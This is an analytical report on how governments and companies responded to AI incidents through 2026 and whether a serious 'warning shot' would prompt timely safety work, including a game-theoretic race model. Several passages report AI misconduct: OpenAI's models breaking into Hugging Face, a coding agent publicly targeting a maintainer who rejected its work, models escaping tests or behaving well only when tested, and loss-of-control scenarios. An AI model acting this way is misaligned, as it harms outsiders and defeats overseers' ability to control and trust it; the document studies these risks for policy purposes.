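In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women, and some of children, to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days.

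Governments that could use existing laws acted first. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on January 12, 2026, and the European Commission opened one on January 26, both under laws that already governed online platforms.

The EU's new law took longer. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. They agreed on the text in May, and the package took effect on July 27. The ban began to apply on December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026), about 11 months after the scandal began.

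The EU acted quickly on the ban compared with the AI Act, which took more than three years to pass. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 for other reasons, so legislators could attach the ban to an existing bill. Few people were willing to defend the apps in public.

Visible victims had not been enough to bring about a ban before. In September 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an AI app to make naked images of more than 20 girls, and newspapers around the world reported it. Three months later, negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act without banning such apps. The Grok scandal was larger and involved one of the world's best-known companies.

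The Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). In the same law, legislators banned the practice that had just caused an outcry and delayed rules meant to prevent less visible harms.

The US Congress has been more active on sexual images than on most AI harms. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act, which the House passed 409 to 2, made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. On January 13, 2026, during the Grok scandal, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as having passed only the Senate.

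### Chatbots and teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His death became widely known in October 2024, when his mother sued the company. Three months later, a California senator introduced a bill, and his mother testified for it.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed that bill, SB 243, in October 2025. Since January 2026 it has required companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The companies must also remind minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is a machine and that they should take a break. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors.

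Companies changed their products before the law took effect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, and OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT about a month later. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November. Families could sue without a new law, so the courts could put pressure on companies sooner than legislators.

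Congress had not passed a similar law by December 2026, although these victims were young and named, and their cases were widely reported. Its members have made several proposals. In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed banning AI companions for minors. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) describes a less restrictive bill from April 2026, which would require family accounts and parental consent for children under 13 and give parents tools to monitor use. Legislators who agree that chatbots have harmed teenagers can still disagree about whether to ban minors from using them or supervise their use.

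### The US Congress after July 2026

On July 21, 2026, when OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a House bill to require a "kill switch" in the most powerful AI models.

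The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for not having a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. The larger fine is less than a fifth of the $109 million a day that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so a leading developer could afford it for some time.

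Congress responded to the incident mostly with ideas that predated it. A California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 already included a shutdown requirement. On the same day as the kill switch bill, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent reviews and report dangerous incidents. They had released a draft of their plan on June 4 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to have the Energy Department test advanced AI dates from 2025.

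Members of Congress also asked for information and legislation. Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive 16 questions about the attack, with answers due by October 1, and announced plans for a subcommittee investigation. Ten House members from both parties wrote a letter calling the recent incidents "warning shots" and asking for urgent legislation. Rep. Lori Trahan's office published part of the letter in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

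The most promising talks took place in the Senate, among majority leader John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. People familiar with the talks said the main motive, more than the attack, was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction.

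The dates make it doubtful that Coxon's resignation led to the bill, though it may have made the senators hurry. Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, reports that on July 30 Klobuchar promised to advance a bill with Thune "immediately" after the August recess. News of the resignation came weeks later, in September. The bill also built on one that the two senators had moved through committee in the previous Congress.

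Other legislators did respond to the resignation. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked for a special committee on AI. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, cites Coxon as the reason and does not mention Hugging Face. Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, cited hacking by AI agents when they asked for a vote on their own bill. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the attack became public just before the August recess and the resignation just after it.

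Congress had only a brief chance to pass an AI law before the November elections. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft on September 14 that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, called the window before the elections "essentially shut". The House was about to leave for a six-week recess. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

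The Senate talks reportedly stalled over enforcement. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relays a Punchbowl report that Anthropic wanted developers to disclose risks publicly but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to obtain injunctions. OpenAI was urging Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements. Both companies supported legislation in general, but it remained unresolved what the government should be able to order them to do.

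California moved faster, with bills that legislators had introduced in 2025. By mid-September Newsom had signed SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The deadlines are January 2028 and January 2029, so neither law would provide a quick check on a model released in 2026.

The elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, and AI became an issue in their contest for Senate leader. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, cited recent cyber disruptions and promised mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies. Senator John Hickenlooper, another Democrat, complained in a letter that the Senate was acting "too slowly" and suggested considering a ban on AI systems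 that improve themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

In December the kill switch proposals and other AI bills were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The new majority will not be able to legislate alone. Hickenlooper expects the Democrats to hold at most 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes there, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans.

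### Why some officials oppose new rules

House Speaker Mike Johnson argued in September that AI companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he also warned that a moratorium on AI development would end the United States' lead over China. Trump called the fears a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

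Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a more moderate case. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass lighter rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

Johnson's first argument has some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in the summer of 2026, though no law required it. But Google did not disclose its own incidents for two months, and employees argued in their July letter that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Johnson's argument about China applies mainly to proposals for a general pause, such as the one from Senator Bernie Sanders. The FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill would not stop AI development.

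Trump is right that the government has some power over AI, as the June export controls showed, but those controls governed who could use a model. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, notes that no law guarantees that a company can shut down a model that escapes its control.

Some opposition comes from people who want stricter rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Some safety advocates dislike the FRONTIER Act because it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. A bill can therefore lose votes from people who think it does too little as well as from people who think it does too much.

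### Did the incident change public opinion?

The available polls can't show that AI incidents increased public support for rules, which had little room to grow. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults and found that 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, and 80% wanted the government to keep such rules even if AI developed more slowly. A Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited in December 2026 found that 91% wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

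The 11-point difference between the polls, 80% and 91%, doesn't establish a rise, because question wording alone could account for it. In the Gallup survey, the same people's answers to two questions differed by 17 points.

Longer-running Pew Research Center polls, which repeat the same question, suggest that public opinion can change without a disaster. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and was still 50% in 2025. People seem to have become worried after AI became familiar, although prominent experts' warnings about extinction were also in the news that year.

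The incident may have made AI more important to people who already wanted rules. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters who dislike data centers may have been thinking about electricity bills. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign.

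Broad support also isn't enough to pass a law. Polls found that roughly nine in ten Americans favored wider background checks on gun buyers in 2013, when the Senate bill fell six votes short. Public demand for AI rules was broad before July 2026, but most voters did not choose candidates based on the issue, and the politicians who decided which bills came to a vote could ignore it with little political risk.

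### International promises

International bodies can act only when their members agree, and so far their members have agreed only to promises. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google and Meta, which both had incidents in 2026.

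Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported on November 23. The timetable is optimistic, since governments needed more than three years to negotiate the WHO Pandemic Agreement, even after COVID-19 had killed millions.

### What best explains who acted

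| Case | Harm | First government action | Binding result | Power already in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, California | One pedestrian badly hurt | Suspension after 22 days | The suspension | Yes |
| Waymo, California | No reported injuries | Freeway ban on November 11, 2026 | The ban | Yes |
| Anthropic's models, US | None reported | Export controls in June 2026 | Controls, lifted the same month | Yes |
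| Grok's sexual images, EU | Part of an estimated 3 million images worldwide | Investigation after one month | Ban after 11 months | For investigation only |
| Chatbots and minors, California | Deaths of teenagers | Bill 11 months after the first death | Law signed after 20 months | Only through the courts |
| Hugging Face attack, US Congress | Limited damage to a company | Bill two days after OpenAI's admission | None by December 2026 | Partly |

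Severity explains little. The deaths of teenagers led to a law more slowly than a roadblock that hurt nobody led to a freeway ban.

Governments' existing authority to act best explains how quickly they respond to AI incidents. The Grok scandal is the clearest evidence, because governments were reacting to the same harm and the same victims. Governments that already had the power to block a website did so within two weeks, while the EU took 11 months to apply a new ban. Part of that gap reflects the difference between a temporary block and a permanent law. Officials must also choose to use their authority, and US nuclear regulators failed to act on the 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse.

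When a new law is necessary, agreement on a remedy seems to matter more than visible victims. Congress heard from grieving parents for two years without agreeing on a rule for chatbots. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, covers catastrophes that had not yet harmed anyone, but it passed because it required safety frameworks that the leading companies already published. Victims probably help by making opposition embarrassing, which may be why the EU was able to ban nudification apps in 2026 but not in 2023.

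These are a few well-known cases, and governments may have ignored many incidents that attracted less attention. The cases are also hard to compare because governments tend to have the power to act where they had agreed on a remedy before an incident. California's DMV could act against Waymo partly because legislators had long accepted that the state should license cars. There is no comparable agreement about AI models, and Congress would need one before it could give the Department of Homeland Security the shutdown power in Lieu's bill.

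## Would a serious AI incident prompt enough safety work in time?

A serious AI incident would probably prompt more safety work, but that work would probably be too little or too late unless companies and governments had planned it beforehand. Such a warning shot would solve the problem only if four premises are all true.

1. A serious but recoverable incident will come before an irreversible one.
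2. People will recognize it as a warning and blame AI for it.
3. It will change what companies and governments want to do.
4. They will then do the right things, soon enough, and keep doing them.

The events of July 2026 make the first premise fairly plausible. The fourth is the weakest because it asks for the most.

### Will a recoverable incident come first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) makes the best-known argument against waiting for a clear sign. It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had decided independently, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did so in only three of the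 eight groups.

Yudkowsky thinks each student tried to look calm and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but it lets everyone leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky predicted that nothing would do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as people can. He expected every sign to be open to dispute until AGI existed. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it.

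Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that people rarely get such an alarm for any danger, including fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people with calm companions stayed in the room even though a fire alarm also sounded. Grace thinks concern usually builds gradually, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early.

Developments since then favor Grace's view. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, although no event had settled the matter. Fortune (2026) notes that Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google that year, to speak freely about AI risk, had less effect than Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026. We would expect this if concern had been growing in between. But concern may grow too slowly. One reader commented on Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, that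 the general lack of alarms is itself the problem, because people never reach the point where everyone knows that everyone else is worried.

Yudkowsky's essay is about signs that AGI is near, so it does not rule out a disaster that alerts people to the danger. But *Will there be warning shots?*, published later on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligent system would not make the clumsy mistakes that would let people shut it down in time. Any recoverable disaster would therefore have to come from a weaker system. The damage also need not grow in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

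Weaker systems already misbehave visibly, though. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding agent that researched a software maintainer who had rejected its work and then targeted the maintainer in public. More failures of this kind seem likely because AI abilities are uneven. A model can be excellent at finding security flaws but poor at judging whether anyone will notice. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a badly behaved model has little time to wait for a perfect opportunity.

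The chance that a warning comes first depends on how likely recoverable AI disasters are compared with irreversible ones. If they are ten times as likely in any given year, a recoverable one will come first about 91% of the time (10 ÷ 11). That leaves a 9% chance of a permanent loss without warning, which is large. The ratio of ten is a guess, and we can't estimate the true ratio from past incidents if the most dangerous systems are also the best at avoiding notice.

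### Will people blame AI for it?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, argues that people infer that an event is a warning shot rather than observe it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. Many people found the threats funny because the chatbot could not carry them out. By definition, a warning shot does not do the harm it warns of, so anyone who wants to dismiss it can. Similarly, in experiments, people often took fewer precautions after a near miss that left no damage.

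Early false alarms may make this worse. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the same website as the essay on warning shots, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's AI systems was sentient. It argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, so others rightly dismiss it, then dismiss later alarms out of habit even after the danger has become real. The Hugging Face attack is a partial counterexample. Many people did call it a warning shot, perhaps in part because there was a victim outside OpenAI.

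The public could learn less about AI from an epidemic that someone started with its help, even if the epidemic killed far more people. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI policy, points out that investigators could trace Chernobyl's fallout to one Soviet reactor, while the origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. AI's part in an epidemic would be even harder to establish. The virus itself would not show whether a chatbot had helped its maker. The developer's records might, but only if the company had kept them, connected them with the outbreak and chosen to disclose the connection. If the maker had run a freely downloadable model on their own computer, the developer would have no records at all.

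Gomez and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody confirmed that AI had helped, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The case did not meet the team's criteria for AI incidents that need an international response. The team also notes that an AI developer may see a dangerous request without learning what came of it, while officials who see the harm know nothing about the request.

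Other harms have no single moment that could serve as a warning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. These problems were common before chatbots, so the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused any of them. But if ChatGPT did worsen some of them, no single event would alert the public.

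### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

Even if everyone agreed that AI had caused a disaster, companies and governments might go on racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first circulated in December 2025, models two rivals who are both close to building AGI. Each must decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so. Their expected payoffs are

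deploying first = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy = SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of a safe AGI, S is the share of that value that goes to the side that did not deploy, and π is the probability that the system is safe. D is the loss that each side suffers if it is not safe, and I is the cost of deploying. The term (1 − π)D is the same in both lines because a global disaster hurts both sides, whoever causes it. It therefore cancels out, and deploying first is better than letting the rival do it whenever

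V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

D does not appear in this condition. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the gap between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because each side deploys there despite expecting to lose by it. (The rearranged condition printed in Tan's proof does not follow from these thresholds, but the region is real.)

Suppose a safe AGI is worth $1 trillion, all of it goes to the winner (S = 0), deploying costs $0.1 trillion, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The table compares a disaster that costs each side $5 trillion with one that costs each side $50 trillion.

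| Expected payoff | D = $5 trillion | D = $50 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying first | −$0.3 trillion | −$9.3 trillion |
| Letting the rival deploy | −$1.0 trillion | −$10.0 trillion |
| Advantage of going first | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

Making the disaster ten times as bad does not change the advantage of going first, but it widens the suicide region, the range of prizes for which the two sides would deploy at an expected loss. With the smaller disaster, that range runs from $0.125 trillion to $1.375 trillion. With the larger one, the upper limit rises to about $12.6 trillion. Tan concludes that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself, because people would mainly learn from it that the damage, D, is larger than they had thought.

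It could even speed up the race. Suppose one side thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%. Going first prevents the riskier deployment, which is worth 0.1 × D, or $0.5 trillion with the smaller disaster and $5 trillion with the larger. In this version, the people most afraid of a disaster have the most reason to hurry, provided they trust their own systems more than their rivals'.

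### What the race model assumes

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one side holds back, the other will deploy anyway. In the example, both sides would get zero if neither deployed, which is better than losing $0.3 trillion. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable once the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. In that case, a frightening incident could help, because a larger D makes restraint more attractive. Tan replies that the RAND paper describes the choice before a race begins, while *Strategic Preemption* describes a race already under way. Which model fits probably depends on whether each side can check that the other has stopped.

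The comparison also leaves out what a leader could gain by waiting. Suppose the rival is a year behind, and a year of safety work would raise the chance of a safe system from 80% to 95%. With a $5 trillion disaster, the leader's expected payoff would rise from −$0.3 trillion to $0.6 trillion, so it should wait. Here the size of the disaster matters a lot. Tan accepts that a leader who could reliably verify its lead would have reason to put safety first, but warns that the lagging side might rush out an unsafe system if it saw it was about to lose.

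A real incident would change more than D. After watching AI systems escape their tests, a company might lower its estimate of π, the chance that its next system will be safe. That would weaken the motive to race, because an unsafe system wins no prize. In the example, a fall in π from 80% to 50% would cut the advantage of going first from $0.7 trillion to $0.4 trillion. π would have to fall below 10% to remove the advantage, so this effect could slow the race without stopping it.

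The consequences of a small incident also do not fall equally on both sides. OpenAI, not its competitors, had to answer for the attack on Hugging Face. Consequences that fall only on the company responsible do not cancel out, which may be why visible incidents have changed companies' behavior even though the model predicts that shared disasters would not.

Liability breaks the cancellation in the same way. If the side that deploys an unsafe system must pay a penalty P, its payoff falls by (1 − π)P while its rival's stays the same. In the example, P would have to exceed $3.5 trillion to remove the $0.7 trillion advantage, because the company expects only a 20% chance of paying it. Setting P at twice D, or $10 trillion, would make the winner's decision match what is best for both sides together. Tan admits that nobody could post enough money to cover a global catastrophe. But a smaller penalty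 would still help. With P at $1 trillion, the smallest prize worth racing for would rise from $0.125 trillion to $0.375 trillion.

Tan proposes collecting the penalty as a deposit before deployment, since nobody could enforce it after a global catastrophe. A company would forfeit its deposit if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the system did any harm. The deposit could be smaller than Tan's equations suggest. In the equations, a company pays only if its system fails, so it would take a $3.5 trillion penalty to make the company in the example give up the race. If the company were certain to lose its deposit, $0.7 trillion would be enough.

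Sharing the prize would also work, since neither side in the example would gain by going first if the loser received 44% of the value of a safe AGI. Tan's conclusion about warning shots therefore doesn't cover an incident that led governments to impose liability or share the prize, because that would change the race.

### When a crisis leads to lasting rules

Two reviews of past crises examine what turns a shock into reform. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, compared the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and identified four factors: how leaders frame the event, whether somebody has legitimate authority to act, whether channels for acting already exist, and whether the main players' incentives align. The Option Space looked for international agreements after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the discovery of the ozone hole and several epidemics,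 and lists five conditions that overlap heavily with Chatham House's factors.

| What helps | Chatham House | The Option Space | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause that few people dispute | Part of framing | Yes | Clear for some hacking, poor for epidemics |
| Harm that several countries share | Part of framing | Yes | Limited so far |
| Institutions ready to act | Two factors, authority and existing channels | Yes | Some national bodies, no strong international one |
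| Governments that gain by cooperating | Yes | Yes | Weak between the United States and China |
| A remedy worked out beforehand | Not a separate factor | Yes | Yes for sealing off tests, no for controlling far stronger systems |

Chernobyl met nearly all of these conditions. Its fallout crossed much of Europe, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had experts who could draft a treaty. Within five months, governments agreed on two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping countries respond.

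The ozone treaty took longer. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and the chemical industry resisted regulation for about ten years. By the time scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, the UN Environment Programme had prepared a framework for negotiations and the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

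The WannaCry cyberattack shows how much a response can depend on existing institutions. The attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain, which had recently set up a national cybersecurity center, centralized its handling of such attacks. Few international rules followed, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of any institution with the jurisdiction to make them.

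Neither list is a tested theory. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and a handful of well-known cases can't show which conditions are necessary. The Option Space calls its list a rough map, not a predictive model. The 2011 Fukushima accident is hard to explain with that list. The IAEA already existed and nobody doubted the source of the radiation, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. One possible reason is that the Chernobyl treaties already covered the most obvious gaps.

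Safety measures adopted after an early failure can still serve as a model after a later one. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and let operators compare their performance with one another. The accident had done no harm across borders, so no treaty followed. After Chernobyl, seven years later, the world's nuclear operators copied the institute's methods for an international association.

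### Would the response be the right one?

Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" is a reason to doubt that a serious incident would prompt enough safety work in time. Yudkowsky argues that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number will not become competent after thieves steal a hundred million of them, because a society able to learn the right lesson would mostly have avoided the mistake. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, applied similar reasoning to COVID-19, arguing that the world's response fell far short of what preventing the next pandemic would take.

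The law is too strong as a general rule. South Korea mishandled MERS in 2015, then rewrote its laws and responded well to COVID-19 five years later. COVID-19 itself killed millions of people, yet it prompted only limited action on research that makes viruses more dangerous. *Will there be warning shots?* says this research continued largely unchecked in 2025. According to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, it has lost much of its funding since the pandemic but remains legal.

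A strong response can also be misdirected. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might argue that the world needed more capable AI sooner for defense. A misdirected response could also favor caution. *Will there be warning shots?* cites the US invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which had little to do with Iraq. Some officials already wanted that war, and the attacks gave them an opening. Similarly, a minor disaster caused by a weak AI system could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government already wanted one. The response could also be excessive. US regulators approved no new commercial reactors between Three Mile Island and 2012, which supporters of nuclear power regard as a serious mistake.

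The book's website also argues that AI companies know too little about their models to learn from failure. After a fire killed three astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the next seven moon landing attempts succeeded. AI companies can rarely trace bad behavior to its cause inside a model, so they retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare. This is a serious problem for any remedy that has to change what a model tries to do, but it matters less for isolation and monitoring, which protect outsiders even when nobody understands why the model misbehaved.

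### Plans made before a crisis

If reform depends on what is ready when a crisis comes, the useful work is to prepare for one. Chatham House recommends investing beforehand in government AI safety institutes, technical networks and draft agreements that governments can activate quickly. The Option Space suggests using smaller incidents to test how countries coordinate and to develop modest policies they can apply immediately.

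Gomez and colleagues worked on an earlier step, deciding which incidents officials should hear about. Their framework assesses each incident against eight criteria, including whether AI contributed, how severe the harm was, whether the harm could cross borders and whether other incidents share the same root cause. The result is a decision to escalate the incident to international coordination, issue an alert or take no international action. Applied to ten documented incidents, the criteria led to five escalations, two alerts and three decisions to take no action.

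Three kinds of event would trigger escalation before anyone was hurt: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system. This follows the World Health Organization's requirement that countries report even a single case of smallpox. Existing AI laws mostly use harm as the trigger. Gomez and colleagues point out that under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, which may happen months after the theft.

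The team also wants officials to add up small incidents with a common cause, as European financial firms already must for computer failures. For example, each of Grok's sexual images might fall below a threshold for serious harm, but together they would exceed it.

The proposal tests its own criteria on only ten incidents and acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. For continuing harms it proposes a different trigger, an abnormal rise above a normal level, but nobody has enough data to say what the normal level is. Developers hold most of the relevant data and have the least incentive to report it. That is a reason for governments to make reporting mandatory, but they would have to do so before the incident they hope to learn from.

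Plans can also go unused. The United States rehearsed a pandemic in 2019 and still responded slowly in 2020. Yudkowsky advises anyone who intends to work on AI safety "later" to write and publish their best plan every six months, even if it is embarrassingly poor. A government could do the same, and practice regularly to check that its plan still fits the technology, since a two-year-old plan probably would not.

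### How AI differs from floods and epidemics

Much of the evidence on whether harm leads to protection comes from natural hazards. AI differs from them in ways that make enough timely safety work after an incident more likely in some respects and less likely in others.

There is no long record of AI disasters. A town with 50 years of flood data can estimate its risk without another flood, but AI companies must rely on tests and theory. This makes neglect before an incident more likely. However, people would learn more from the first severe AI disaster than from the tenth, so the reaction afterward should be larger, as it probably was among New Yorkers outside the official flood zone after Hurricane Sandy.

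The risk from AI also changes quickly. Old flood records remain a fair guide for decades, but a year without incidents from last year's AI models is weak evidence about next year's models. A remedy designed for one incident may not work for the next, so lasting protection is harder to achieve even if people remember the first incident.

Some AI dangers, unlike floods, involve intelligent adversaries. Hackers look for weak points in defenses, and a capable model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. Safeguards therefore lose value unless somebody keeps improving them, and a period without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for floods. But repeated attacks may keep companies alert, as dengue and bird flu probably kept health officials in East Asia alert.

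The small number of decision-makers favors a fast response. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, whereas millions of households must each decide whether to buy flood insurance. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's admission. But one careless AI company could harm everyone, unlike a household that goes without flood insurance. If five companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a safeguard, the chance that all five kept it would be only 59% (0.9⁵).

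Fast growth in risk is the difference that weighs most against waiting. Suppose the yearly chance of an irreversible AI disaster is 0.1% when the warning comes, and that it triples every year until governments respond. If they take two years to respond, the total risk over that period is about 0.4%. If they take five, it is about 12%, compared with 0.5% if the yearly chance had stayed constant. The tripling rate is invented, but with any rapid growth, most of the risk falls in the last years of the delay.
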